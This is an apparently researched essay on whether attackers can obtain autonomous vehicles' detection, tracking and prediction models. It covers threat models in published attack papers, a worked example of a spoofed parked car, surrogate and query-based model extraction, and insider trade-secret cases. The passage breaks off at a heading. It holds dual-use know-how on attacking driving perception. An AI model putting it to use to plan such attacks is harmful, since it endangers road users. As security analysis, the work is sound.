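# How an attacker could obtain a vehicle's detection, tracking and prediction models

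## What the three models do and what it means to obtain them

An automated vehicle turns sensor readings into steering and braking commands through a chain of programs called its driving stack. Three of these programs deal with other road users. The detection model finds the objects near the vehicle at one moment, the tracking model links those detections over time into a history of each object, and the prediction model forecasts where each object will go in the next few seconds. Security researchers have shown that a person outside the vehicle can make such models err, for instance by placing objects beside a parked car, and many of their attacks require a copy of the victim's models. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that an attacker could get all three models by social engineering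 (deceiving or persuading someone with access), by reverse-engineering an identical vehicle, or more easily if the vehicle runs open-source software. Whether this is plausible depends first on what the models consist of and how much of each an attacker needs for it to be useful.

### From point cloud to forecast

The stack that Lou and colleagues describe begins with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each sweep produces a point cloud D, a set of points where the pulses hit surfaces. The detection model turns the cloud into a set of boxes, B = M_det(D). Each box gives an object's centre coordinates, dimensions, heading (the direction it faces) and a confidence score. The tracking model, M_track, matches each new box to an object from earlier sweeps and outputs the history X, which contains every tracked object's coordinates, velocity, acceleration and heading over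 the last few time steps. From this history, the prediction model computes Y = M_pred(X), the coordinates of every object at each of the coming time steps. A planner then uses the objects' latest states X⁰ and the forecasts Y to compute the vehicle's own path, P = M_plan(X⁰, Y).

Little information passes from one stage to the next. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on merging the stages, notes that modules often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and that modular designs still lack a practical way to stop errors from accumulating along the chain. A prediction model that receives only these descriptors does not have the point cloud, so it cannot check whether an odd position came from a real movement or a bad bounding box.

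### One parked car, three frames

Suppose a car is parked at the roadside and an automated vehicle, the victim, approaches in the next lane. Let x be the distance in metres along the road from the victim's present position, and y the distance in metres to the left of the middle of its lane. The parked car's centre stays at (30.0, −3.0), and the frames are half a second apart. All the numbers are invented. In the third frame, objects beside the car distort its outline in the point cloud, and the detector places the box 0.4 metres too far forward and 0.4 metres too close to the lane.

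| Frame | True centre | Detected centre | Velocity from the last two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (30.0, −3.0) | (30.0, −3.0) | none yet |
| 2 | (30.0, −3.0) | (30.0, −3.0) | (0, 0) m/s |
| 3 | (30.0, −3.0) | (30.4, −2.6) | (0.8, 0.8) m/s |

The jump is small enough for the tracker to link the third box to the same car. But over half a second it amounts to a velocity of 0.8 metres per second along the road and as much across it, so the history now shows the stationary car pulling out at 45 degrees. The simplest prediction model, which assumes the car keeps its latest velocity, puts it at (32.8, −0.2) after three seconds, in the middle of the victim's lane. A victim travelling at 10 metres per second would reach the same stretch of road at that moment, so the planner has to brake or swerve.

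An error of 0.4 metres is plausible. Lou and colleagues tested object placements around parked cars in 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and in one scene they recorded themselves. The boxes mostly shifted by less than a metre in each direction. The heading errors fell into clusters, some near 3 radians, which is almost a half turn and means the detector had the car facing backwards.

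### Trained networks and hand-set rules

The detection model in a current LiDAR stack is normally a trained network. Some designs flatten the point cloud into a view from above, while others divide space into small cubes or work on the points directly. In all of them, the weights determine the model's behaviour. These are typically millions of numbers learned in training. Many prediction models are also trained networks. For their dataset experiments, Lou and colleagues trained their own copies of a published detector, PIXOR, and a published predictor, Trajectron++.

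A tracker often contains no trained network. A common design combines a motion filter with an assignment rule. The filter predicts each known object's current position. The assignment rule pairs these predictions with the new boxes to minimize the total mismatch, and the filter then corrects each object's state part of the way towards its box. The result depends on a few constants, which set how far to correct, how large a mismatch rules out a pairing, and how many missed frames end a track.

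These constants affect the forecast. If the filter in the parked-car example corrects only halfway, the third position becomes (30.2, −2.8), the false velocity halves, and the forecast for three seconds ahead becomes (31.4, −1.6), which puts the car across the edge of the lane instead of in the middle. An attacker therefore needs to know the constant. But obtaining the tracking model here means learning a few numbers, and someone who knew the method and could watch the tracker's output for a while could probably estimate them. This is much easier than obtaining a detector's weights.

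This shortcut doesn't work for every stack. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, reports that detection, tracking and prediction are separate submodules in Autoware and Apollo, two widely used driving platforms. It also covers newer methods that merge tracking with detection, prediction or both. When tracking is part of a larger network, its behaviour also depends on trained weights.

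### What a gradient is worth

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. To search for one, the attacker first needs a number that measures success. Lou and colleagues use the distance between the forecast for the parked car and the victim's own planned path, and look for changes to the parked car's recorded state that reduce this distance. The gradient lists how much that number would change if each input changed slightly.

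For the parked car, with the simple prediction model and no filtering, the forecast y after three seconds equals 7 times the y of the third box minus 6 times the y of the second. An error of 10 centimetres in the newest box then moves the forecast by 70 centimetres. With the half-way filter, the same error moves it by 35 centimetres, so an attacker who got the filter constant wrong by assuming no filtering would misjudge the effect by a factor of two.

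A network's formula is too long to read off like this, but anyone who holds the weights can have software compute the gradient for all inputs at once, in a single backward pass that takes about as much computation as running the model a few times. Without the weights, the crudest method is to change one input, run the model, and repeat for every other input. For a cloud of 30,000 points with three coordinates each, that takes 90,000 runs for a single step of the search.

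Gradients also show an attacker where a model is weak, which may not be where intuition suggests. The simple rule above is almost as sensitive to the second frame as to the third. AgentFormer, a learned predictor that takes five past states, is much more sensitive to the newest state than to the oldest. When Lou and colleagues used gradients to disturb only the oldest state, the average distance between the forecast and the victim's path fell from 6.3 to 5.9 metres. Disturbing only the newest reduced it to 3.9 metres. They attribute this to the way the model re-expresses all coordinates relative to the current frame.

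Even an attacker who has all three models cannot compute a gradient through the whole stack, because an assignment rule makes a discrete choice. Moving a box slightly leaves the pairing unchanged until, at some point, it flips. Lou and colleagues identify such non-differentiable steps as an obstacle and work around them by following gradients through the prediction model only. They find suitable places for the objects by trying candidates on the detector, which requires being able to run the detector but not seeing its weights.

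### Degrees of possession

White-box access means that the attacker knows a model's architecture and weights and can compute with them. With black-box access, the attacker can at most feed the model inputs and see its outputs. Definitions vary slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving AI, includes the sensor parameters. Both allow for a "gray box" in between, which covers most of what a thief or tinkerer might realistically obtain.

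The least an attacker can obtain is the architecture, meaning the network's layers and how they connect, which is often published. The architecture determines the form of the calculation but doesn't include the weights, the numbers learned in training. The attacker can train a network with the same architecture on public driving data and compute gradients on it. This network is called a surrogate model, and an attack prepared on it and then tried on the vehicle's model is called a transfer attack. Training the same architecture on different data produces different weights, so the gradients are useful only to the extent that the surrogate resembles the vehicle's model.

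Source code adds what programmers wrote, including how the software crops and scales the points before they reach the network, which low-confidence boxes it discards, and often the tracker's constants. An attacker with the code may therefore have the whole tracker if it has no trained parts, but usually not the whole detector, because the detector's weights are in a separate file produced by training. NIST notes that access to code and parameters can be crucial for stronger white-box attacks even when the attacker cannot modify either, and a trained network's behavior depends mostly on its parameters.

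A vehicle carries a compiled program, which consists of processor instructions without the programmers' names and comments. Someone who gets it running outside the vehicle can feed it inputs and read the boxes or forecasts it produces. Otherwise, they can only take the file apart. The weights must be in the program or stored with it, but the manufacturer may have encrypted them, rounded them to fewer digits or rearranged them for a particular chip. A program built for driving normally contains only the forward calculation, so anyone who wants gradients must first reconstruct the network in other software.

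Weights are usable if ordinary machine-learning tools can load them and the attacker also has the matching architecture. This gives the attacker full white-box access, which means they can compute exact gradients and make as many attempts as their hardware allows, without a vehicle nearby or anyone noticing. If the manufacturer retrains the network and sends out an update, the attacker's weights no longer match the model the victim runs.

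With query access, an attacker can try inputs on the model without possessing it. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate gradients. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, far fewer than the crude method above would suggest. However, that figure relates to online services, where a query is a file upload. For a vehicle on the road, a query is a physical scene, and the visible response is a picture on a display or light braking, several stages after the model outputs its detection boxes.

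With enough of a model's outputs, an attacker can train a functional copy, which behaves much like the original without having the same weights, and compute gradients on it as on any surrogate. NIST cites work showing that exact extraction from queries is impossible in general. One reason is that swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from queries which arrangement the owner has. The same work found that extracting even a copy with identical behaviour is computationally prohibitive in the worst case. Neither result rules out an approximate copy, which may be enough for an attacker who wants one false forecast for one parked car.

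### When there is only one network

All of this assumes that the vehicle contains three separate models. That was a safe assumption in 2022, when Shen and colleagues wrote that industry-grade systems predominantly used the modular design and that end-to-end networks, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one trained model, served only for demonstrations. That assumption is no longer safe. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced the entire stack from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single neural network. Their account is not a technical disclosure by Tesla, but the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has also contrasted its "end-to-end" network with competitors' modular systems, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future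 of self-driving*.

A vehicle that runs one jointly trained network may have no separate M_det to steal. An attacker would need the whole network, and learning a tracker's constants would not give them part of it. But the network would be more useful to them than the separate models. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that joint training works because gradients can flow from the output back to the raw sensor input. An attacker with the weights could use the same gradients, without the discrete steps that forced Lou and colleagues to split their search in two.

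The label "end-to-end" does not settle which case applies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term increasingly overloaded and points out that many systems under that name keep a learned internal structure. For example, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a model that passes training signals from end to end but still produces explicit objects and predictions of what other road users will do. Its components also exchange learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so a forecast can depend on much more than the short history X. The vehicles carry smaller "student" models that Waymo derives from larger "teacher" models, so a person who took a teacher from the company's servers would not have the exact model that drives the car. According to Waymo's *10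 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate AI-based layer on board checks every path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. An attacker who wanted to rehearse a complete attack on such a vehicle would have to obtain that layer too.

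## What published attacks assume about access to the models

A paper about an attack normally includes a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The researchers choose these assumptions themselves, so the threat model is good evidence of what they and their reviewers find believable, but it does little to show that anyone could obtain a vehicle's models.

Lou and colleagues assume the attacker has comprehensive knowledge of the victim's driving stack, enough to query and analyse all three models. They describe how the attacker could get that knowledge in only two sentences. The attacker could use social engineering against the manufacturers' system designers or reverse-engineer the stack, and the overhead "can be lower" if the stack is open source. They don't say how much lower. They report no measurements for any of the three routes, including cost or duration,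 and no examples of anyone succeeding or failing. The passage's only references are to two open-source stacks, one of them Autoware.AI. Lou and colleagues didn't need to try a route because they trained the networks for their dataset experiments themselves and built their own test car.

The passage also omits some practical difficulties. A system designer may know the architecture well without having the file of weights, and may not work for the car manufacturer if a supplier wrote the software. Lou and colleagues consider an attacker who learns the victim's route only after the vehicle has set off. By then, the attacker would already need to have all three models, in the version the vehicle is running that day.

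### Buying, renting and knowing an insider

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies road patches that mislead automated lane centering, a driver-assistance feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane. The attacker is assumed to buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer it to get full knowledge of the lane-centering system. Sato and colleagues write that others have already shown this to be possible on Tesla Autopilot, and that some production systems are open source. The attacker also needs camera footage from driving the same type of car along the target road, and a motion model of the car, which can be built from published specifications such as the wheelbase.

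An attacker can easily obtain a car with lane centering, since anyone can buy or rent one from the makes that Sato and colleagues list, including Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo. Lou and colleagues assume the victim is a LiDAR vehicle that plans its own path. Shen and colleagues point out that consumers can buy partial automation, while driverless systems go into taxis, buses, trucks and delivery vehicles. Someone who hires a robotaxi doesn't get long, undisturbed access to its computer. An attacker could still buy or rent a consumer car that has LiDAR, but would first have to find another way to get hold of a fleet vehicle.

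Other papers rely on an insider. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, describe malware that alters a vehicle's camera images. It keeps each false movement within the noise that the tracker's motion filter expects, so the attacker has to know what the filter assumes. They say the attacker can learn the design from open-source stacks such as Apollo or get source code through "a rogue employee". They "intentionally and explicitly skirt the problem of defining the threat model" and ask instead what someone could do with the source code and a live camera feed, which they can answer without knowing how often employees leak code.

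In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attack detection models that merge camera and LiDAR data, using only printed patches that the camera sees. They assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, which might come from reverse-engineering the victim's perception system, using open-source systems or exploiting insider leaks. But open-source systems wouldn't provide the model needed for this attack. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they studied are not yet in any open-source production-grade stack. Apollo and Autoware.AI run detection separately on each sensor and merge the results afterwards, whereas the attack targets networks that combine the data earlier.

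Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, repeat the buy-or-rent argument in nearly the same terms as Sato and colleagues, including the appeal to Tesla Autopilot. Their attack slows a detection model down until the vehicle is reacting to a scene that is seconds old. They tested it in a simulator on Pix2Seq, a research network that outputs its detections one element at a time. They argue that Pix2Seq is fast and accurate enough for a vehicle to use, but they don't show that any production vehicle uses it, and an attacker who took a Tesla apart would get Tesla's network instead. In their threat model, the attacker has "some knowledge" of the perception module in one paragraph and complete knowledge in the next.

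### Smaller demands in 2026

Two papers from 2026 assume less access than Lou and colleagues did, or at least offer an alternative to it. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for much the same result, a parked vehicle that seems to pull out, but they use a painted pattern and target a vehicle that relies on cameras. Their attacker either has white-box access to the detection model only, or prepares the attack on a surrogate model and transfers it. They explicitly assume that the attacker has no knowledge of tracking, prediction or planning, and they don't say how the attacker would get access to the detection model.

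It is not entirely clear how much less access this attack requires. Before designing the pattern, Ju and colleagues search for the false movement that would disturb the planner most by running a "downstream pipeline" of prediction and planning. This is consistent with the threat model if the attacker assembled the pipeline from public parts as a stand-in, but if it is the victim's, the attacker knows more than the threat model allows. Their experiments used two such pipelines, both built from research components, so a stand-in is at least easy to obtain.

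In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the car and gradually leads the victim to a different destination. The victim runs one end-to-end network. *Beyond Crash* considers one attacker who has the network's architecture and weights, or a representative model that behaves similarly, and another who has no access and relies on the attack transferring from a different model.

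In the body of their paper, Sun and colleagues claim only that an informed attacker could infer "key properties", such as the likely architecture, from the car's make, model and public information. But in a note under one of their tables, they state without a reference that the weights themselves "can be obtained based on the car's make and model". An attacker who knows the make and model may be able to tell which weights a car probably runs, but would still need to get the file.

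Papers also label access inconsistently, so a "graybox" result from 2026 may assume more access than a "gray-box" result from 2021. Sun and colleagues call the attacker with the weights "graybox" because it cannot see the victim's live outputs or planned route. Lou and colleagues call their attacker white-box, although it cannot see the victim's live sensor data either. In the gray-box attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, the attacker always lacked internals such as the weights.

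Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, assume that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's systems and has the perception model's architecture, parameters and training procedures through infiltration, an insider or model extraction. They also let the attacker alter messages between the car's components, including steering commands, so the attacker has little need of a stolen model. The vehicles are small research cars that drive at one to two metres per second.

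| Paper | What the attacker must have | Stated route | Source given for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Source code of the stack and a live camera feed | Open-source code; rogue employee | Apollo and one further reference for open code; none for the employee |
| Sato and colleagues | The complete lane-centering system | Buy or rent the car and reverse-engineer it; open-source code | Tencent's work on Tesla Autopilot; openpilot |
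| Cheng and colleagues | The camera-LiDAR detection model | Reverse engineering; open-source systems; insider leaks | "Lambert, 2021" for reverse engineering; none for the others |
| Lou and colleagues | Detection, tracking and prediction models | Social engineering; reverse engineering; open-source code | Two open-source stacks; none for the others |
| Chen and colleagues | The perception module | Buy or rent the car and reverse-engineer it | None beside the mention of Tesla Autopilot |
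| Ju and colleagues | The detection model or a surrogate | None | None |
| Sun and colleagues | The driving network, a representative model, or neither | Make and model of the car | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The perception model and its training procedures | Infiltration; insider; model extraction | None |

### Where the citations lead

The evidence for these routes comes from very few sources, and only the open-source routes lead to weights. The clearest case is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that Sato and colleagues both cite and attacked. Their method uses gradients through the lane-detection network, which requires its weights, and they got those from a public release. This is good evidence about cars that run openpilot, but it provides very little information about manufacturers that keep their software private.

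The references to Autoware.AI and Apollo are limited evidence that an attacker could obtain a vehicle's models. The code is public, but an operator can retrain the networks on its own data and publish nothing, including the new weights. Lou and colleagues claim a lower overhead only "for the vehicles employing open-source AD systems", so the claim depends on how closely the victim's software matches the public version.

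For closed systems, the evidence all comes from research on Tesla's Autopilot. Sato and colleagues cite this research, by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, to show that an attacker can gain full knowledge of a production system. The lab reached the structure and outputs of networks in the car but did not show a set of weights that others could load. Sato and colleagues write that the Tencent team got Autopilot to follow fake lane lines made of white stickers, and they criticise the team for not generating its perturbations systematically. An attacker would use the weights to generate perturbations systematically, so this attack, the best known on a production car, seems to have worked without full knowledge of the system.

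Cheng and colleagues' threat model cites the news report as "Lambert, 2021". It appears to be an article by Fred Lambert of Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, on a hacker who displayed the output of Tesla's depth-estimating network. If so, it is evidence that someone could read a network's outputs inside a car he controlled, and someone with enough outputs could try to train a functional copy. But Cheng and colleagues' attack requires complete knowledge of a camera-LiDAR network, and the article concerns the outputs of a camera network.

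Lou and colleagues mention social engineering, Jha and colleagues a rogue employee, Cheng and colleagues insider leaks, and Nguyen and colleagues insider access, but none of them cites a reference or a real case for these claims. The omission is odd because technology companies do sue former employees over stolen files, and a court record would be better support than most of what these papers cite.

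Some authors rely on precedent instead. Cheng and colleagues call their white-box assumption congruent with earlier work and list five attack papers, including the one by Sato and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also note that earlier attacks on cameras and LiDAR made the same assumption. These references show that the assumption is customary, but they mostly lead to another threat model rather than to an account of someone obtaining a manufacturer's model. A claim can also lose its supporting reference from one paper to the next. Sato and colleagues cite a reference for their statement about Tesla, whereas Chen and colleagues write that the Tesla case has demonstrated feasibility and give no reference there.

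### What the surveys counted

Two surveys show how common these assumptions are. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) selected 21 papers from 9,748 search results. All 21 reported how the attack affected the behaviour of a whole vehicle, usually a simulated one. The most common assumption was white-box access to the model combined with black-box access to the rest of the system. Only four of the papers used black-box access to the model.

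Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often don't state their threat models explicitly, so they had to infer many of them from the description of the algorithm. At least two assessors read each paper, and the attacker's knowledge was among the categories on which the assessors disagreed most at first. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that relying on white-box access makes attacks less realistic, unless the model leaks or the attacker's surrogate closely resembles it.

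Their definition of white-box access differs from what most published attacks need. It requires the code that created the model and the data used to train and test it, but omits the weights. Someone with the code and data could train a very good surrogate, but would still not have the victim's weights.

The earlier survey by Shen and colleagues covers work up to 2022 and counts more attacks. Of the 54 attacks, 36 (66.7%) assumed white-box access, 13 (24.1%) gray-box and 5 (9.3%) black-box. Most of the gray-box and black-box work was recent, and Shen and colleagues welcomed it as more practical. None of the attacks targeted prediction or planning, and the later taxonomy records only one that did, so this literature has only recently begun to consider attackers who need the prediction model as well as the detector.

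Shen and colleagues also counted how many works included a system-level evaluation, meaning a test of how the complete vehicle behaves, in simulation or on a road. Only 16 of 63 (25.4%) did, compared with 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech and speaker recognition. The 63 works are apparently the 54 attacks plus 9 defences, since some of the 53 papers contribute more than one entry.

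Because those tests are missing, most of the literature in that survey doesn't show which of the three models an attacker needs to cause an effect on the road. Researchers who test a detector on its own learn what an attacker with the detector's weights can do to it, but not whether the tracker would have smoothed the error away or whether the attacker would have needed the tracker's constants to prevent that.

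Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to cost. They estimate that a real automated vehicle costs about $250,000, which is more than most academic groups can afford, even without the test site and engineering time. An ordinary car with lane centering costs far less, and renting one costs less still. But the field's assumption that an attacker can easily get an identical automated vehicle is hard to reconcile with the explanation that its own laboratories cannot afford one.

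### The case for the strongest attacker

Assuming white-box access is still reasonable, because an attacker who has the models can do everything that an attacker without them can do, and so can cause at least as much harm. A defence that holds against the informed attacker therefore also holds against those who know less, and the defender doesn't have to guess what has leaked. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers in the same way, by assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key.

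Chen and colleagues come close to this argument when they justify the white-box setting by saying it should bring deeper insight and more robust defences. Nguyen and colleagues use the phrase "worst-case scenarios", but it refers to cars without special defences, not to how much the attacker knows.

The argument is sound, but it applies to the best attack an informed attacker could possibly find, while a paper reports only the best attack that was found. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search with full access makes a vehicle brake hard in 60 of 100 scenes. The worst case is then at least 60, but it might be 80, and someone with less knowledge and a better method might reach 70. The published number is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and treating it as an upper bound would require proof that no other search could do much better.

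The result also measures only how much full access to Pix2Seq helps an attacker in a simulator. It is a reason to run the same test on a car that uses another detector, followed by a tracker and a planner.

Most importantly, the argument has no bearing on whether anyone can get the models. Researchers are free to assume that the attacker has the weights, but the claim that an attacker can obtain them by reverse-engineering a car is a factual one about cars and about attackers' skills and money, and it needs its own evidence. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues write that risk depends on the probability of mounting an attack as well as on the damage. If one attacker in two could get the models, the expected harm from this kind of attack would be 500 times what it would be if one in a thousand could, even though the attack experiment would be the same in both cases.

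The published attacks also don't show that secrecy is worthless. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues advise against assuming that concealing information about the system improves security, because nearly all the attacks they reviewed succeeded without such information. Most of those attackers did have the model, though. The review therefore suggests that hiding the system design gives little protection when the detector's weights are in circulation, but it doesn't show how the same attackers would have done without the weights. Cheng and colleagues suggest that companies could respond to their white-box attack with better protection against model leaks. That would help only if real attackers can fail to obtain the model, and the white-box assumption is that they already have it.

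## Court cases and leaks: driving software taken through people

Engineers have left driving companies with source code, circuit drawings and LiDAR designs, and the resulting court cases provide evidence about insiders that the threat models lack. "Social engineering" is a loose term for three ways material can leave through employees. An engineer may copy files for himself, usually to take to his next job. An outsider may recruit or bribe an employee to hand files over. Someone may also trick an employee into disclosing information unintentionally. An attacker can try bribery or deception, but can't make an engineer steal to further his own career. To benefit from that kind of theft, the attacker would have to be the engineer or get the files from him afterwards.

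Six of the seven cases below concern individual engineers who copied files, or allegedly did, mostly when leaving for a competitor. In the seventh, a start-up accused its former chief executive of recruiting one of its managers. None of the cases involves an outsider deceiving an employee.

### Three prosecutions over Apple's car

Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for Apple's self-driving car project until 2018, when he told the company that he planned to work for XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reports that Apple's security staff found he had transferred 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, including a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board. Cameras had also recorded him taking circuit boards and a server from the laboratory. He pleaded guilty to one count of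 trade-secret theft in 2022, under an agreement that remained sealed. A judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). Prosecutors had asked for a year, according to 9to5Mac.

Jizhong Chen was also a hardware engineer. *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets* (Laursen, 2019) reports that prosecutors charged him in January 2019 over files that contained manuals and schematics. He had pleaded not guilty, according to *Another Former Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Car Secrets for China* (MacRumors, 2023).

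Weibao Wang, the employee in that headline, allegedly took material much closer to what an attacker would want. The six counts in the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023), cover the project's entire autonomy source code; its tracking, behaviour planner, motion planner and architecture design; and descriptions of its hardware. If "tracking" refers to the tracking model, Wang allegedly had one of the three models that Lou and colleagues' attacker needs, probably with its hand-set constants. The complete source code should also have included the programs around the detector and the predictor.

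Wang didn't design any of this, but he had broad access to the project's databases through his job on the annotation team, which worked on algorithms to speed up the labelling of real-world objects. Prosecutors date the alleged offence involving the complete source code to August 2016, five months after he joined. But the copy that agents found at his home in June 2018 was of the code as it stood around his departure that April, so he had presumably copied it more than once. He had last opened most of the files while working for the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. Prosecutors don't describe him passing anything to that company. These all remain allegations, because he flew to Guangzhou on the night of the search and no court has tried him.

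### Google, Tesla, Valeo and WeRide

Anthony Levandowski led the LiDAR engineering team in the Google project that later became Waymo. His indictment, *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), alleges that he downloaded about 14,000 files on one day in December 2015 and moved them to his personal laptop three days later. He resigned in January, while negotiating with Uber about his new company. The 33 counts cover circuit designs for LiDAR sensors, presentations, instructions for calibration and testing, and a progress report. The only models among them simulate a laser circuit. The calibration instructions might help someone imitate the sensor, but none of the listed files would show an attacker how a detector responds to a point cloud.

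Levandowski admitted downloading thousands of files but pleaded guilty to only one count, for the progress report, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. The judge sentenced him to 18 months and called the case "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The criminal case grew out of Google's 2017 lawsuit against Uber. The companies settled four days into the trial, and the judge referred the matter to prosecutors, according to FreightWaves' *Central figure charged with theft in autonomous vehicle trade secrets case*.

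Guangzhi Cao worked on the neural network behind Tesla's Autopilot. In its complaint, Tesla (2019) accused him of backing up more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account, including complete repositories of firmware, Autopilot and neural-network source code. He left in January 2019 to head the camera perception team at XPeng's XMotors.

Cao admitted the uploads but denied that he had used the code or given it to anyone. *Hazards of the Digital Age*, a case study by the law firm Steptoe, recounts his explanation that he had deleted the files before leaving, smashed a thumb drive with a hammer and flushed it down a toilet. Tesla called the thumb-drive story "unbelievable". Ren's *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations* reports that the two sides settled in April 2021, with an apology and a token payment from Cao. According to InsideEVs'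 *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*, a neutral reviewer compared the two companies' code and found no Tesla technology in XPeng's system. There is no public evidence that the code went any further than Cao's own copies.

In a more recent case, the French car supplier Valeo accused its engineer Mohammad Moniruzzaman of copying all its parking and driving-assistance source code to a personal computer in April 2021, before he moved to the chipmaker Nvidia. Both companies were working on a project for Mercedes-Benz. According to the complaint, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA hires ex-Valeo staffer, who gets busted with trade secrets*, he also took documents explaining the technology, which would have made the code easier to understand. A German court convicted him.

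Nvidia dismissed the engineer and tried to reverse his contributions to its code, according to Midpage's summary of an American ruling, *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). Nvidia denied using Valeo's code. The judge found enough circumstantial evidence that Nvidia had benefited for a jury to decide the dispute, but the companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

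Only WeRide, a self-driving start-up, alleged recruitment. It said that its former chief executive, Jing Wang, founded a competitor called AllRide and began recruiting Kun Huang while Huang was still WeRide's head of hardware technology, according to Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020). In 2019 a judge considered WeRide likely to win and barred the defendants from using or disclosing the disputed source code and schematics, according to Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction to Autonomous Vehicle Company WeRide* (2019). The alleged theft never came to trial. AllRide had purged emails, wiped laptops and servers and corrupted source code. The court responded with terminating sanctions, which decide a case against a party for its misconduct, and the companies then settled, according to Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle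 Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020).

| Person and company | Material taken or allegedly taken | How the company found out | Apparent motive | Proven, admitted or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Circuit-board drawings within 24 GB of data; circuit boards and a server | Security investigation; cameras | Job at XPeng | Admitted one count |
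| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Manuals and schematics | – | – | Alleged; not-guilty plea |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | Entire autonomy source code, tracking, planners, architecture, hardware descriptions | Review of access logs after he left | Job at a self-driving developer | Alleged; no trial |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | About 14,000 hardware files, mainly LiDAR; a progress report | Not explained in the indictment | His own company, which Uber bought | Downloads admitted; guilty plea for one document |
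| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | Firmware, Autopilot and neural-network source code | Investigation after he left | Job at XMotors, according to Tesla | Copying admitted, use denied; settled |
| Mohammad Moniruzzaman, Valeo | Parking and driving-assistance source code and documents | Former colleagues recognized the code in a video call | Work at Nvidia | Convicted in Germany; suit against Nvidia settled |
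| Kun Huang and Jing Wang, WeRide | Source code and schematics | – | Their own company, AllRide | Alleged; sanctions for destroyed evidence, then settled |

### Source code without the weights

In the published accounts, none of the seven accusations mentions model weights. The companies could legally have claimed them, since Fenwick's *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures* lists trained model weights as possible trade secrets, along with source code and training datasets. A company that sues also has good reason to mention the most valuable thing it has lost.

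In its complaint, Tesla distinguished between two kinds of source code. The Autopilot source code runs in the car and uses the neural network to interpret camera images. The neural-network source code does not run in the car directly. Engineers use it to train the network on "a massive dataset". Someone with that code would know the network's architecture and how Tesla trained it, but would still have to supply the data. Tesla was drawing on a fleet of more than 500,000 cars at the time, and it didn't accuse Cao in the complaint of taking any of their recordings. An outsider who ran the code on public driving data would get only a surrogate model, though probably a better one than published papers alone would allow.

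Some of the copied material may have included weights. Programmers sometimes store a trained network in the same repository as the code that loads it, and an accusation about "entire" source code doesn't list every file. Prosecutors also tend to charge the items that they can most easily prove to be secret, so an indictment may leave out other files that were taken. The cases therefore give good support to Jha and colleagues' assumption that a rogue employee could supply source code, but much weaker support to any threat model in which an insider supplies a ready-to-run detector.

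Stolen code also goes out of date. Cao's last backup was in December 2018, well before Tesla switched to a single network, so his copy would now reveal little about how a new Tesla drives. An attacker who obtained Wang's alleged copy could have used it only against Apple's test cars, because the company had no self-driving car on sale.

### Bribery, deception and accidents

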